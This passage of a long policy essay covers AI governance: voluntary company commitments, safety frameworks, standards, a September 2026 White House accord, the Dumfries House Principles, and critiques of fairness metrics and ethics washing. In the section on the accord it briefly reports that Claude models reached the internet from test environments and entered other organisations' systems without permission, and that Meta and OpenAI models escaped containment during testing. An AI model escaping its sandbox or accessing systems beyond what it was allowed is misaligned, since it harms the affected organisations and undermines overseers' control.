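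Four of the seven companies (OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic) founded a trade body, the Frontier Model Forum, later in July 2023. Fortune (2023) described these companies as well placed to lend their expertise in a poorly understood field, but noted that an association of rivals raises questions. According to PYMNTS, the forum aims to advance safety research, identify best practices, share knowledge with policymakers and academics, and support applications such as early cancer detection. None of these aims involves disciplining members. Amazon and Meta, which had also made the White House commitments, joined in 2024.

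The Seoul commitments of May 2024 addressed the gap over red-teaming. The sixteen companies promised to state in advance what level of risk they would find intolerable, how they would keep their models below it, and what they would do if a model reached it. Each company chose its own level, and promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. They also promised to say who was accountable internally, and to publish all this in a safety framework before the next summit, in France in February 2025.

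### How a safety framework works

Anthropic published the first widely known framework in September 2023, before the Seoul meeting, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed. The three companies' frameworks differ in detail but use similar logic.

The company first names the dangers it considers severe. These usually include help with biological or chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI development. For each danger it sets a capability threshold, a level of ability at which its existing safeguards would no longer be enough. It then tests new models to see whether they are close to that level.

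Suppose the threshold is "substantial help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon". The company might ask two groups of non-specialists to plan a harmless task that requires similar skills. Both groups may use the internet, but only one may use the model. If experts give the plans an average of 25 points out of 100 without the model and 55 with it, the model has added 30 points. The company must then decide whether 30 points is "substantial".

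If a company decides that its model is dangerous, the framework calls for safeguards chosen beforehand, such as stronger protection for the model's weights and a program that blocks questions about dangerous pathogens. The company is supposed to hold back the model until the safeguards are ready. Some frameworks also provide for a pause in training, because thieves can steal even an unreleased model.

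Anthropic applied stricter safeguards when it released its Claude Opus 4 model in May 2025 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with weapons. It had not established that the model had done so, and a law that required proof of danger would have allowed the company to wait.

The same example shows how much depends on the company's judgement. The company writes the threshold, designs the test and interprets the score, and it stands to lose if the model crosses the threshold. A framework makes the company's reasoning visible, so critics can object when the company departs from it. This restrains the company only if it publishes enough for outsiders to notice a departure and cares what they think.

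### Voluntary standards

Safety frameworks concern a few developers of frontier models. Two more general standards are open to any organisation that builds or uses AI.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, on instructions from Congress. The framework divides the work of managing AI risk into four functions. A bank with a lending model would "govern" by giving named people responsibility for it, and "map" by listing its purpose and who could suffer from a wrong refusal. It would "measure" by testing, for instance, how often the model rejects creditworthy applicants in each group, and "manage" by deciding whether to repair, restrict or abandon the model. NIST lets the bank decide how large a gap between groups is acceptable.

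ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published in December 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies and routines an organisation uses to control its use of AI. The organisation must assess risks and effects on people, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct the problems it finds. Unlike the NIST framework, the standard lets an organisation hire an outside certifier to examine its system and issue a certificate. The certificate covers how the organisation manages AI in general, so a company could follow every required routine, accept a risk that others would reject, and still be certified while selling a biased program.

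Supporters of such standards expect the market to enforce them, with large customers refusing to buy from suppliers who lack a certificate. This can work when a bad product harms the buyer, but it is less promising when the product harms someone else, such as a rejected loan applicant, who has no say in which software the bank buys.

### The September 2026 accord

Current US policy rests on a two-page document that Trump and six company leaders signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. Chief executives Sundar Pichai, Mark Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei signed for Google, Meta and Anthropic. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Microsoft and Amazon, which had both made the 2023 commitments, did not sign. The text is headed "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", but Trump published it as an accord on "super intelligence". *AISN #83* (Hiscott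 and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that this is his preferred name for AI in general.

The wording quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* sets out four layers of control:

1. **Internal controls.** Each company monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. The areas include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. The company also ensures that its models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
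2. **An internal team.** The team checks that the controls are working and that someone fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** This independent body assesses whether the controls are working.
4. **A board committee.** Independent directors receive reports from the people who run the controls and from both sets of checkers, and make sure that the company deals with what they find.

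Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, connects the clause about hacking to recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Models at Meta and OpenAI had also got out of the environments meant to contain them during testing.

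The six companies also promised to meet regularly to work out common safety standards. They accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the four measures into law. Zuckerberg told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing they would ever do.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The accord creates no new legal requirement, and the White House announced no means of enforcing it. Asked about misuse, Trump said the Department of Justice, the FBI and the CIA would deal with bad actors. Duball noted that he left out the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers and so might have punished those that broke their promises.

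Of the four layers, outside audit goes furthest beyond the earlier commitments because it lets someone other than the company check its work. But the auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended, so an auditor could truthfully report that a weak control works as designed. The accord also names no auditors, according to Human Resources Director's *Trump says AI firms will self-police, so employers should too* (2026). Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, objects that the accord leaves the companies free to define their own oversight.

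Cato's response was more favourable. Londono describes the accord as a path towards a self-regulation standard for frontier AI, but adds that it leaves other questions about governing these systems unanswered. The accord also does nothing about the patchwork of state laws that worried Londono a few days earlier, because a voluntary agreement cannot override them.

### The deadlines

The accord contained no dates. In October, the administration's new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work and told the companies to report incidents. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes its warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated". The task force, which the Director of National Intelligence chairs, then met the companies on 3 December and agreed a timetable. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors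 to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the dates from a White House statement of that evening:

| What each company has undertaken | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for its technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
| Adopt minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
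| Aim to convene a committee of independent directors, who will review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

(The December list has SpaceX, xAI's parent company, in place of xAI.)

Dates make the promises easier to check, since anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. They are less help in judging the quality of the result. Each company is due to have an auditor a month before it needs standards for the auditor to apply. It has no deadline for finishing the audit, and it need only "aim" to meet the date for the board meeting.

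Journalists disagree about how firm the timetable is. LaCasse, in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, calls the deadlines binding but adds that nobody knows what, if anything, will happen to a company that misses one. Semafor, which first reported the dates, called the accord itself "nonbinding", as quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026).

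### The Dumfries House Principles

The day after the task force met, King Charles presented ten principles for AI at Buckingham Palace. He had invited industry leaders to Dumfries House in Scotland in September to consider whether they could champion a common set of principles. The Ditchley Foundation, a British charity concerned with transatlantic relations, helped run further confidential talks that led to the ten principles, according to its *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026).

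The foundation developed the principles with Nvidia, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and others, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026). Under the principles, AI should serve people and the environment, its benefits should be shared fairly, and humans should remain responsible for the decisions with the greatest consequences. LaCasse adds that developers are to make their models "safe, honest and transparent by design" and keep them under human control.

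British newspapers nicknamed the document "Machina Carta", after the 1215 charter that limited the power of English kings. It has much less legal force than the name suggests. The foundation does not intend it to prescribe a regulatory system, and Thesis9's *Are the King’s ‘Machina Carta’ AI Rules Legally Binding?* (2026) notes that it carries no penalties.

In form, the principles are closer to the ethics statements of the late 2010s than to the Seoul commitments, which at least required each company to publish a threshold. Thesis9 sees some value in a public statement that critics could later quote back at the companies. A promise to hire an auditor by 31 December will be easier to use this way than a promise to be honest by design.

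## The objection that ethics is not a property of software

The Dumfries House Principles assume that developers can design safety and honesty into a product. Critics from law, sociology and computer science itself disagree. They argue that whether a system is ethical depends on who uses it, on whom and for what, so nobody can determine this by testing the software alone.

In the earlier example, a welfare agency's program wrongly flagged 100 honest people in group A and 40 in group B. One agency could stop payments to everyone flagged until an investigator has visited, which would leave those 140 people without money. Another could use the same program to send everyone flagged a letter offering help with the claim form, and the 140 would only get a letter they didn't need. Every fairness metric would give the same result for both agencies, because the program and its flags are identical.

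Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, argue that fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment or the criminal courts. They say it is a category error to call a program fair in isolation. Their criticism comes partly from within the field, as two of the five helped to develop disparate impact removal, a method for correcting biased data.

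### Five traps

Selbst and colleagues describe five "traps" for people who try to build fair programs. Most of their examples come from US courts, where programs estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a hearing or commit a crime before trial. A judge then decides whether to release the defendant, set bail or order detention.

Developers fall into the **framing trap** when they test only part of the system that produces the outcome. A vendor may guarantee that its risk categories keep racial disparity below some limit, but judges don't follow the scores consistently. Suppose a program passes this test by recommending detention for 30 of 100 Black defendants and 30 of 100 white ones. If the judge follows every recommendation for Black defendants but releases half of the white defendants recommended for detention, the court detains twice as many Black defendants as white ones.

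The **portability trap** is reusing a program, or a definition of fairness, in a setting it doesn't suit. Programmers prize reusable code, and sorting job applicants is mathematically much the same task as sorting defendants. But an employer who wrongly shortlists someone wastes an hour on an interview, while a court that wrongly rates someone as dangerous may keep that person in jail. Selbst and colleagues compare this to the light bulbs and generators that French engineers designed for West Africa, which failed there partly because the engineers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity.

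The **formalism trap** is the mistake of treating a formula as the whole meaning of fairness. In US employment law, the 80% rule is only the first step, though developers often treat it as the legal limit. An employer who falls below it can argue that the hiring test is related to the job and necessary for the business. The applicant can reply that the employer refused an equally effective test that discriminated less. Legality also depends on the employer's reasons, which a table of outcomes doesn't show. It is illegal to fire someone because of her race, but it may be legal to fire her for being late.

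The **ripple effect trap** is to overlook how people change their behaviour once a program is introduced. In sentencing, a risk score bears on one purpose of punishment, keeping dangerous people away from potential victims. Selbst and colleagues count at least seven purposes, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution, and worry that judges will come to favour the one the score informs. Defendants may adapt too. The COMPAS questionnaire asked how many of a person's friends had been arrested, and a defendant who guesses why has a motive to lie.

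Finally, the **solutionism trap**, named after Morozov's term, is forgetting that the best answer may involve no technology. Before anyone builds a pretrial risk program, Selbst and colleagues want it compared with policies that would make it unnecessary, such as a presumption of release for people charged with non-violent crimes.

Better measurement would help with several of these traps. Researchers can record what judges do with the scores, just as the hospital study recorded what doctors did. They can also run a pilot in one court to detect some of the ripple effects, as Selbst and colleagues recommend. The framing trap is therefore a reason to test more of the system. Better measurement helps less with solutionism. It can inform the decision about whether a court should score defendants at all, but it can't settle it, because people who agree on the measurements may still disagree about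 what courts are for.

### Accurate predictions in an unequal society

Green (2021) argues in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* that even a program that made no mistakes could do harm. What Green calls "formal" algorithmic fairness considers only whether the program treats similar people alike at the moment of decision. "Substantive" algorithmic fairness also considers why groups differ before the decision and how the decision affects people afterwards.

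A program that predicted perfectly which defendants would commit another crime would have no false positives or false negatives, so it would satisfy even the fairness metrics that conflict when predictions are imperfect. Green argues, however, that past and present discrimination has left many Black Americans in conditions that make crime more likely, so a court that followed the program would detain a larger share of Black defendants. Detention makes a conviction more likely and later employment less likely. The court would therefore add to the inequality that produced the scores, even though the program satisfied the fairness metrics.

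Cofone and Khern-am-nuai defended fairness corrections partly by arguing that arrest records may exaggerate the difference between groups. Green grants that the difference in crime is real, even after accounting for any bias in policing. This makes the objection harder to answer, because better data would not remove it.

Green would instead change what comes before and after the decision. Better access to education, welfare and housing reduces crime and so could narrow the gap in risk. Courts can also make a high score less damaging. Several US jurisdictions stopped seeking detention for people arrested for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies and saw no increase in reoffending. Other programmes offer practical support to people rated high-risk.

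Green chooses such reforms first, then considers whether an algorithm could help. Sometimes it can. Several states use software to clear old criminal records faster, and statistical analysis has helped campaigners document how stop-and-frisk policing affected minorities. Green also accepts ordinary fairness tests where group differences do not reflect a social hierarchy and the decision does not reinforce one.

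In a related 2018 essay, Julia Powles and Helen Nissenbaum, two scholars of technology and society, called "solving" bias a seductive diversion. They argued that it draws attention away from whether anyone should build a system at all. Fixing bias in a face-recognition program can also make it a better tool for surveillance, because it then works equally well on everyone. Green cites them among critics who argue that algorithms can meet fairness standards and still legitimise unjust institutions.

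### What medicine has that AI development lacks

A company might accept all this and adopt ethical principles broad enough to cover it. *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (Mittelstadt, 2019) explains why those principles may still have little effect. AI principles closely resemble those of medical ethics. A European Commission expert group, for example, chose respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. But medicine supports its principles with four things that AI development lacks.

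Doctors share a common aim. They are supposed to serve the patient's health, and the law reinforces this with a fiduciary duty, an obligation to act in the best interests of someone who depends on your expertise. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (2026) points out that without this duty, a patient could undergo unnecessary surgery and have no way of knowing it was unnecessary. AI companies and their staff owe their main duty to shareholders, and the person a lending program scores is often not even the AI company's customer.

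The medical profession also has a long history of working out what a good doctor does, often after scandals. The abuses of the Tuskegee syphilis study helped bring about the US National Research Act of 1974 and the Belmont Report on research ethics four years later. AI developers, by contrast, come from many disciplines and may never learn whom their work has harmed.

Hospitals also have ethics committees, precedents and detailed policies for turning principles into practice, so a doctor rarely has to reason from "do no harm" at the bedside. Without comparable guidance, two AI developers can sincerely promise fairness and mean incompatible things by it, and they may not discover the disagreement until they have to specify what the program should do.

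The last difference between medicine and computing is accountability. Patients can sue a negligent doctor, and a medical board can take away the doctor's licence. The main professional associations in computing can expel a member, but that person can keep working in the field.

Mittelstadt proposes licences for developers of high-risk AI, perhaps starting with systems built for the public sector, such as face recognition for the police. Sharma proposes an AI profession for similar reasons. But Mittelstadt also wants to shift attention from individual engineers to companies and their business models, because an engineer who puts the public first may damage their career by doing so.

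This is a strong argument against relying on principles, but medicine has not solved the problem either. The doctors in the hospital study had licences, professional codes and duties to their patients, but removed very little of the program's bias. A duty to prevent harm is of limited use to people who can't see the harm, and automated checks can help them see it.

Some researchers are trying to fill the first gap through design. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* considers chatbots as "digital fiduciaries", which would act for the user as a lawyer acts for a client. But a lawyer who betrays a client faces legal consequences, which designers cannot create. Loyalty to the user also would not protect other people, such as someone whose photo the user wants to alter to make them appear undressed.

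### Who the toolkits are for

Toolkits are meant to do some of the translating that Mittelstadt found missing. Wong and colleagues collected 57 candidates and studied the documentation of 27 to see what problems it described, whom it was written for and what work those people were expected to do. Technology companies had helped make 16 of the 27.

The toolkits define the problem differently. Fairlearn's documentation describes unfairness as harm to people. Other toolkits present it as a legal, financial or reputational risk to the company, or as a business opportunity. These framings lead to different priorities, because a harm that nobody is likely to discover or sue over poses little business risk.

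Most of the toolkits are for developers, data scientists, designers and other technical staff. Three are for advocates, and only one, the Algorithmic Equity Toolkit, lists community groups among its users. It gives residents questions to ask officials and vendors about an automated system.

Many toolkits tell their users to consult the people a system may affect, but Wong and colleagues found little guidance on how to identify these people, and little sign that they would have any say over the design. The toolkits also neglect power inside the company. A set of cards from the design firm IDEO says that every team member should feel able to raise a "Pause flag", but a junior engineer needs to know what happens when a manager ignores the flag. Only one of the 27 toolkits, Design Ethically, offered resources for organising at work.

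Wong and colleagues chose the 27 toolkits for variety and for signs that people used them, so their counts don't describe toolkits in general. They also read the instructions without watching teams at work, and teams may fill the gaps themselves. But the pattern fits the objection well. Several toolkits describe fairness as both a social and a technical problem but supply mostly technical help. Wong and colleagues say they want toolkits improved rather than abandoned, with support for non-technical work and collective action.

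### Insufficient, unnecessary or harmful?

The critics have shown that passing a test does not make a system ethical, but this does not make tests unnecessary. Without measurements, nobody would have known that the hospital program underrated Black patients' needs or that face-analysis programs failed on darker-skinned women. Most of the critics accept this. Chatham House denies that any numerical score can rate how ethical a system is, but adds that this is no reason to give up on audits.

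Whether technical checks do harm is a harder question. Engineers can reply to Green that judges decide every day whom to detain, and that defendants cannot wait for better housing policy. In the meantime, a less biased decision with openly stated trade-offs is worth having. Weinberg defended partial fixes on similar grounds.

Green answers that risk programs make detention look like the proper response to risk and so hinder the alternatives. That is a prediction about politics, and it might hold in some counties but not others. Green does not test it by comparing reform in courts that adopted such programs with reform in similar courts that did not.

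The face-recognition audits are some evidence that fixing bias is not always a diversion. They led companies to repair their systems, and according to Abebe, Barocas and colleagues (2019), in *Roles for Computing in Social Change*, further research and advocacy then led governments to question, limit or prohibit face recognition in several settings. The audits' study of error rates therefore helped start the argument that Powles and Nissenbaum feared such work would displace. However, this is only one case, and it had determined campaigners behind it.

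Abebe and colleagues accept much of the criticism but name four ways in which computing can support social change:

- **Diagnostic.** Researchers can measure a problem without claiming to solve it. Latanya Sweeney, for example, found that searches for first names common among African Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements about arrests.
- **Formaliser.** A program needs an exact goal, which gives people something definite to dispute. Some pretrial programs predict whether a defendant will miss any court date, while the law is concerned with flight or violence. Many people miss a hearing because they have no transport or mistake the time, and critics can object to the mismatch because someone had to write the goal down.
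- **Rebuttal.** Technical work can show what technology is unable to do. The proofs that fairness metrics conflict are a good example.
- **Synecdoche.** The word means a part that stands for the whole. A dispute about one program can draw public attention to a much older problem, as the COMPAS dispute did for race in the courts.

They also warn that people aim for a number once they know it counts. Some employers' advisers enforce the 80% rule strictly and neglect other kinds of discrimination. They add that diagnosing a problem well doesn't guarantee that it will be solved, since homelessness is thoroughly documented and persists.

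On this evidence, a check does harm mainly when people let a pass end the discussion. The finding that "error rates were similar in this county's records, before any judge saw the scores" is useful and leaves other questions open. A vendor would prefer to print "this program is fair," which implies that those questions are settled.

### Can a toolkit include the option of not building?

Selbst and colleagues suggest that developers consider the five traps in reverse order, so that they start by asking whether a technical solution is appropriate at all. This question can evidently go on a checklist. HEAT, a recent toolkit that helps companies comply with the European Union's AI Act, even makes answering it the first task.

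*The EU AI Act in Development Practice* (Hollanek, Pi and colleagues, 2025) argues that the Act's rules for high-risk systems assume that the system will be built. Users of the HEAT toolkit must first justify using AI. They define the problem, consider whether injustice contributes to it, and explain what AI would add to the best existing methods, including non-technical ones. They also look up past failures of similar systems. They write down the system's intended use, which is where a model card would normally begin, only after these steps. The toolkit includes examples of "exit doors", or decisions to stop, such as a company's choice not to build a recommendation engine for a gambling product.

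The Cambridge-based academics and Italian AI company that made HEAT tried it on three groups of 3, 17 and 54 people. *A Toolkit for Compliance, a Toolkit for Justice* (Hollanek, Vignali and colleagues, 2025) explains that these sessions examined whether people could use the toolkit and fit it into their work. They were not designed to find out whether the toolkit would lead anyone to drop a system. Users can also skip the material that the law does not require.

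HEAT is mainly for product managers, who may have no power to cancel a system they conclude should not exist. An employer that hopes to sell the system can overrule them or tell the team to write a better justification. The question of whether a system should exist is more useful to someone with the authority to act on the answer, such as the city government of Amsterdam, which abandoned a program for detecting welfare fraud after a pilot showed that it was still biased.

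## The objection that voluntary ethics keeps binding law away

Amsterdam's officials could abandon their welfare-fraud program because they had nothing to sell, but a company that asks whether its own product should exist has a financial stake in the answer. Political critics of voluntary ethics argue that companies have embraced ethics because it lets them settle such questions themselves, and that laws that might have settled them differently are passed late or never.

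### What companies gain by defining ethics

A company that writes its own ethical rules decides which questions count as ethical. It can ask whether its hiring program treats men and women alike without asking whether it should have collected the applicants' data at all. It also decides how much harm is acceptable. In the autumn of 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Politico that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for the benefits of AI. Austin (2026) replies in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that nobody elected Altman to make that choice, and cites a poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation.

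Companies also pay for a good deal of the research on AI ethics. Parviainen lists some of the sums in *Big Tech's Capitalization of AI Ethics*. Google gave Oxford University at least £17 million in the 2010s, mostly for technical work, and Google's parent company also funded research on AI ethics there. Facebook gave the Technical University of Munich $7.5 million in 2019 for a new AI ethics centre. Amazon and the US National Science Foundation each committed up to $10 million over three years to research on fairness. In 2023, sponsors of the field's best-known conference, on fairness, accountability and transparency, could pay $75,000 for a logo at the venue and spoken thanks at the opening and closing.

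Parviainen borrows the term "virtue economy" from Thao Phan and colleagues for an arrangement in which companies buy a good reputation from university ethicists. The ethicists' independence is part of what makes the purchase worthwhile, because approval from a scholar on the company's payroll would impress few people. On this account, a company can benefit from a grant even if the money doesn't change the findings.

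The money has not stopped all criticism. The same conference, under an earlier name, published both the paper on the five traps and a well-known article on ethics washing. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, discloses donations from Google and Meta underneath articles that argue for enforceable rules on those companies. If funding has an effect, it more likely influences which projects exist. A university with a sponsored centre for fairness metrics, and none for studying where to ban face recognition, will produce more papers on metrics. The sums alone can't confirm this, so someone would have to compare what funded and unfunded researchers choose to study.

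### Four accounts of ethics washing

Ben Wagner, a scholar of technology policy, gave the objection its best-known form in the 2018 essay *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. As Parviainen summarises it, "ethics is the new industry self-regulation". Wagner also blamed governments. He argued that those that could not or would not regulate found ethics an easy substitute, because it looked like action but bound no one. He wanted to keep ethics, and proposed tests for telling serious schemes from empty ones. A serious scheme involves outsiders early, has independent oversight, gives reasons for its decisions, sets out what happens when its promises conflict with the law, and does not replace human rights with ethics.

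Bietti (2020), in *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, describes harm to moral argument as well as to the law. Companies and their allies have used the word "ethics" so often to argue for deregulation or self-regulation that people increasingly take it to mean a shallow display of good behaviour. They may then dismiss moral arguments that have nothing to do with public relations.

Jacob Metcalf, Emanuel Moss and danah boyd's 2019 article *Owning Ethics* draws on interviews with "ethics owners", the employees whose job is to handle ethical problems inside companies. It describes three beliefs that limit what these employees can do: that the industry's talented people are the best judges of their own work; that every problem has a technical solution, so ethics should produce something like a checklist or a test; and that ethics must not cost too much in the market. Even if nobody is deceiving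 anyone, an ethics owner working within these beliefs will struggle to argue that a profitable product should not exist but will find it easy to argue for a better bias test.

Tafani (2022), in *What’s wrong with “AI ethics” narratives*, accuses technology companies of deception. Tafani says they deliberately spread AI ethics to escape regulation, and compares them to tobacco companies, which paid for research that suited their business. Tafani argues that they do this by turning political questions into technical ones and collective problems into individual duties. For example, the question of whether an employer may let software judge people's characters becomes a question of how to remove the software's bias. Tafani would ban such systems, arguing that machine learning can predict a person's actions no better than astrology can.

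Tafani's description of how questions change is persuasive, and it fits the toolkits that present fairness as a social problem but offer mostly code. The comparison with astrology goes too far, because the cost model in the hospital study identified many of the patients who would later be expensive. A forecast that is accurate for a group can still be wrong about many of its members, which may be reason enough to keep it out of a courtroom. But the case for a ban then depends on how errors affect people, so it will be stronger in some settings than in others.

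### Wheeler's criticism of the September 2026 accord

Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, has applied the political argument to the companies that build frontier models. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, published shortly before the September accord, Wheeler (2026) argued that someone has to make sure AI companies decide in the public interest. In October, after six companies had signed the accord, he objected that they remained free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. Later that month, in *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) described the companies' plans as a national self-governing structure.

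Wheeler and Bill Baer, a former head of antitrust at the Justice Department, had explained the reasoning that March in Brookings' *The empty national AI policy framework* (2026). They argue that the misinformation and invasions of privacy of the social media era resulted from business decisions, not accidents of technology. In their account, companies fought regulation so that they could write their own rules, then made decisions that saved them money and left the public to deal with the harm. Wheeler and Baer expect the same from AI companies and want an expert federal agency to set standards of conduct. Lina Khan, a former chair of the Federal Trade Commission, made a similar appeal to Congress after the accord. She called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*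 (2026).

Wheeler's objection would stand even if the leaders of all six companies were sincere, because it concerns who sets the standard. It is less clear how much a federal agency would help in the near future, because the president who would appoint its leaders has said that the companies should police themselves.

### Google's council and Axon's board

Two companies tried to answer such criticism by bringing in outsiders. On 26 March 2019 Kent Walker, a senior Google executive, announced an external council of eight people to advise on problems such as face recognition and fairness. It was to meet four times that year. One member was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 Google employees petitioned for her removal because of her statements about transgender people and immigrants. Another member, the privacy researcher Alessandro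 Acquisti, withdrew within days. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, which had never met, and said it would start over.

The council gave no advice, so it is poor evidence of how Google treats unwelcome advice, though critics often cite it as a case of ethics washing. It does show how much control Google kept, since the company chose the members and the number of meetings, and ended the council nine days after announcing it. The employees also had some power, though they had asked for a different member, not for the council to end.

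Axon's AI ethics board lasted much longer. Axon, which sells Taser stun guns and body cameras to police forces, set up the board of outside experts in 2018. The following year the board advised against putting face recognition on body cameras, and the company agreed. In the spring of 2022 the board considered a limited police trial of drones armed with Tasers, and voted eight to four against it. Then a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Board members pleaded with Axon to hold back, but on 2 June it announced that it would develop Taser drones to stop school shootings, a far broader plan than the one the board had just rejected. Nine of the twelve members resigned, and Axon paused the project.

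So the board had real influence over one product but very little over another, which the chief executive was determined to build. The pause came only after a public outcry. The earlier success also proved temporary. In December 2025, police in Edmonton, Canada, began a trial of Axon body cameras that compare faces with a watch list.

### Are companies insincere?

Critics tend to conflate three claims that need different evidence: that companies don't mean what they say, that companies under commercial pressure overrule employees who do, and that voluntary schemes delay legislation regardless of anyone's intentions.

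To show that a company's promise was insincere, someone would have to show what its leaders wanted when they made it. Internal messages would be the best evidence. Lobbying records are the next best, because they show what the company asked for when it didn't expect the public to listen.

In May 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a US Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models. The next month Time magazine published documents showing that in 2022 OpenAI had urged European officials not to treat general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as "high-risk" under the planned AI Act. OpenAI publicly asked for strict rules on future systems but privately sought lighter rules for its current ones. That is self-serving, but a company could honestly hold both positions because they don't contradict each other.

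The fight over California's SB 1047 in 2024 suggests the same. The bill originally proposed a state division with power to create and enforce standards for AI developers. According to CEPA's *A High Voltage Vision to Regulate AI*, industry opposed it and legislators changed it dramatically. The governor vetoed the amended bill. OpenAI, Google and Meta were among the opponents. But Anthropic, after winning several changes, wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, and Elon Musk, who owned xAI, supported it.

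Companies' motives are also hard to judge from their 2026 statements. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reported that on 12 September the four biggest AI companies endorsed slower development, even if it reduced their growth. Analysts and former government evaluators quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were courting public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, found that few people trust the industry, or even the safety advocates from inside it. Either sincere or cynical companies could have issued the September statements, so it would be more informative to see a company postpone a profitable model while a rival released one.

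Some companies have also proposed rules of their own. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework in June, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. Later that month Walker, the executive who had announced Google's council, published *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance* (Walker, 2026), which suggests that an industry-backed body under federal supervision could set safety standards and verify voluntary audits. The charge that companies favour regulation in which they have a large say is therefore better supported than the outdated charge that they oppose all regulation.

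### Do incentives overrule sincere people?

The evidence here would be a record of what ethics staff or advisers recommended and what the company then did. Such records are rare because companies seldom publish internal advice. Axon's is unusually clear because the ethics board members who resigned made the board's vote public. Parviainen reports that in-house philosophers and ethics committees generally have little power over company policy, and ethics staff describe similar frustrations in interviews.

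When Anthropic dropped a safety guarantee for new models in 2026, it said that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *AI Companies Can’t Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, Thomas (2026) uses this to argue that competition is the obstacle to safety, because a company that spends longer on precautions risks losing investors and customers.

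Competition is also a convenient excuse, and outsiders can't easily tell when a company is using it as one. Even so, the claim about competitive pressure has better support than the charge of insincerity, and it matters more for policy. Replacing leaders might be enough if the only problem were dishonesty, but honest replacements would still face the same competitive pressure.

### Do voluntary schemes delay legislation?

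This claim is the most important of the three and the hardest to test. Ideally, researchers would compare similar countries or industries with and without voluntary schemes and see where binding law came sooner, but no study of AI has done this convincingly. Testimony from legislators who held back because of a company's promise would also help.

The American record gives the objection some support. The White House presented the July 2023 promises as an interim measure, according to Tech Brew's *The problem with Big Tech’s voluntary AI safety commitments* (2023). In June 2026 President Trump signed an order that did not compel companies to share information about their latest models. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) said the order let the White House "kick the can down the road" while it considered new rules. After the September accord, by which time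 the interim had lasted more than three years, Duball reported that the United States would stick to self-regulation.

But a delay that follows a promise may have other causes. The 2023 promises did not prevent a binding rule. Three months after they were made, President Biden ordered developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, after winning the election.

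Fear of losing to China is another likely cause. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) reports that Trump cancelled an earlier version of the June order because he did not want anything to "get in the way" of America's lead. It also points out that China largely caught up during four years when it had the world's most burdensome AI regulations, which weakens his reasoning. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* finds similar caution among most states, which worry that strict rules will drive innovation elsewhere. Legislators with these fears might have done nothing even if no company had promised anything.

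Voluntary ethics does not always keep binding law away. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission published voluntary ethics guidelines. One of its members, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, called them "ethics washing made in Europe". He had helped draft a list of uses that Europe should never allow, including the scoring of citizens, and the group had softened it. Five years later the European Union adopted the AI Act, which is binding and prohibits social scoring. Its preamble cites the 2019 guidelines.

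Voluntary schemes therefore don't always prevent binding law. The objection is more plausible for the United States in 2026, where an administration reluctant to regulate could point to the accord as its answer to public worry. Even there, nobody knows whether there would have been a law without the accord.

### Ethics bashing, internal advocates and later laws

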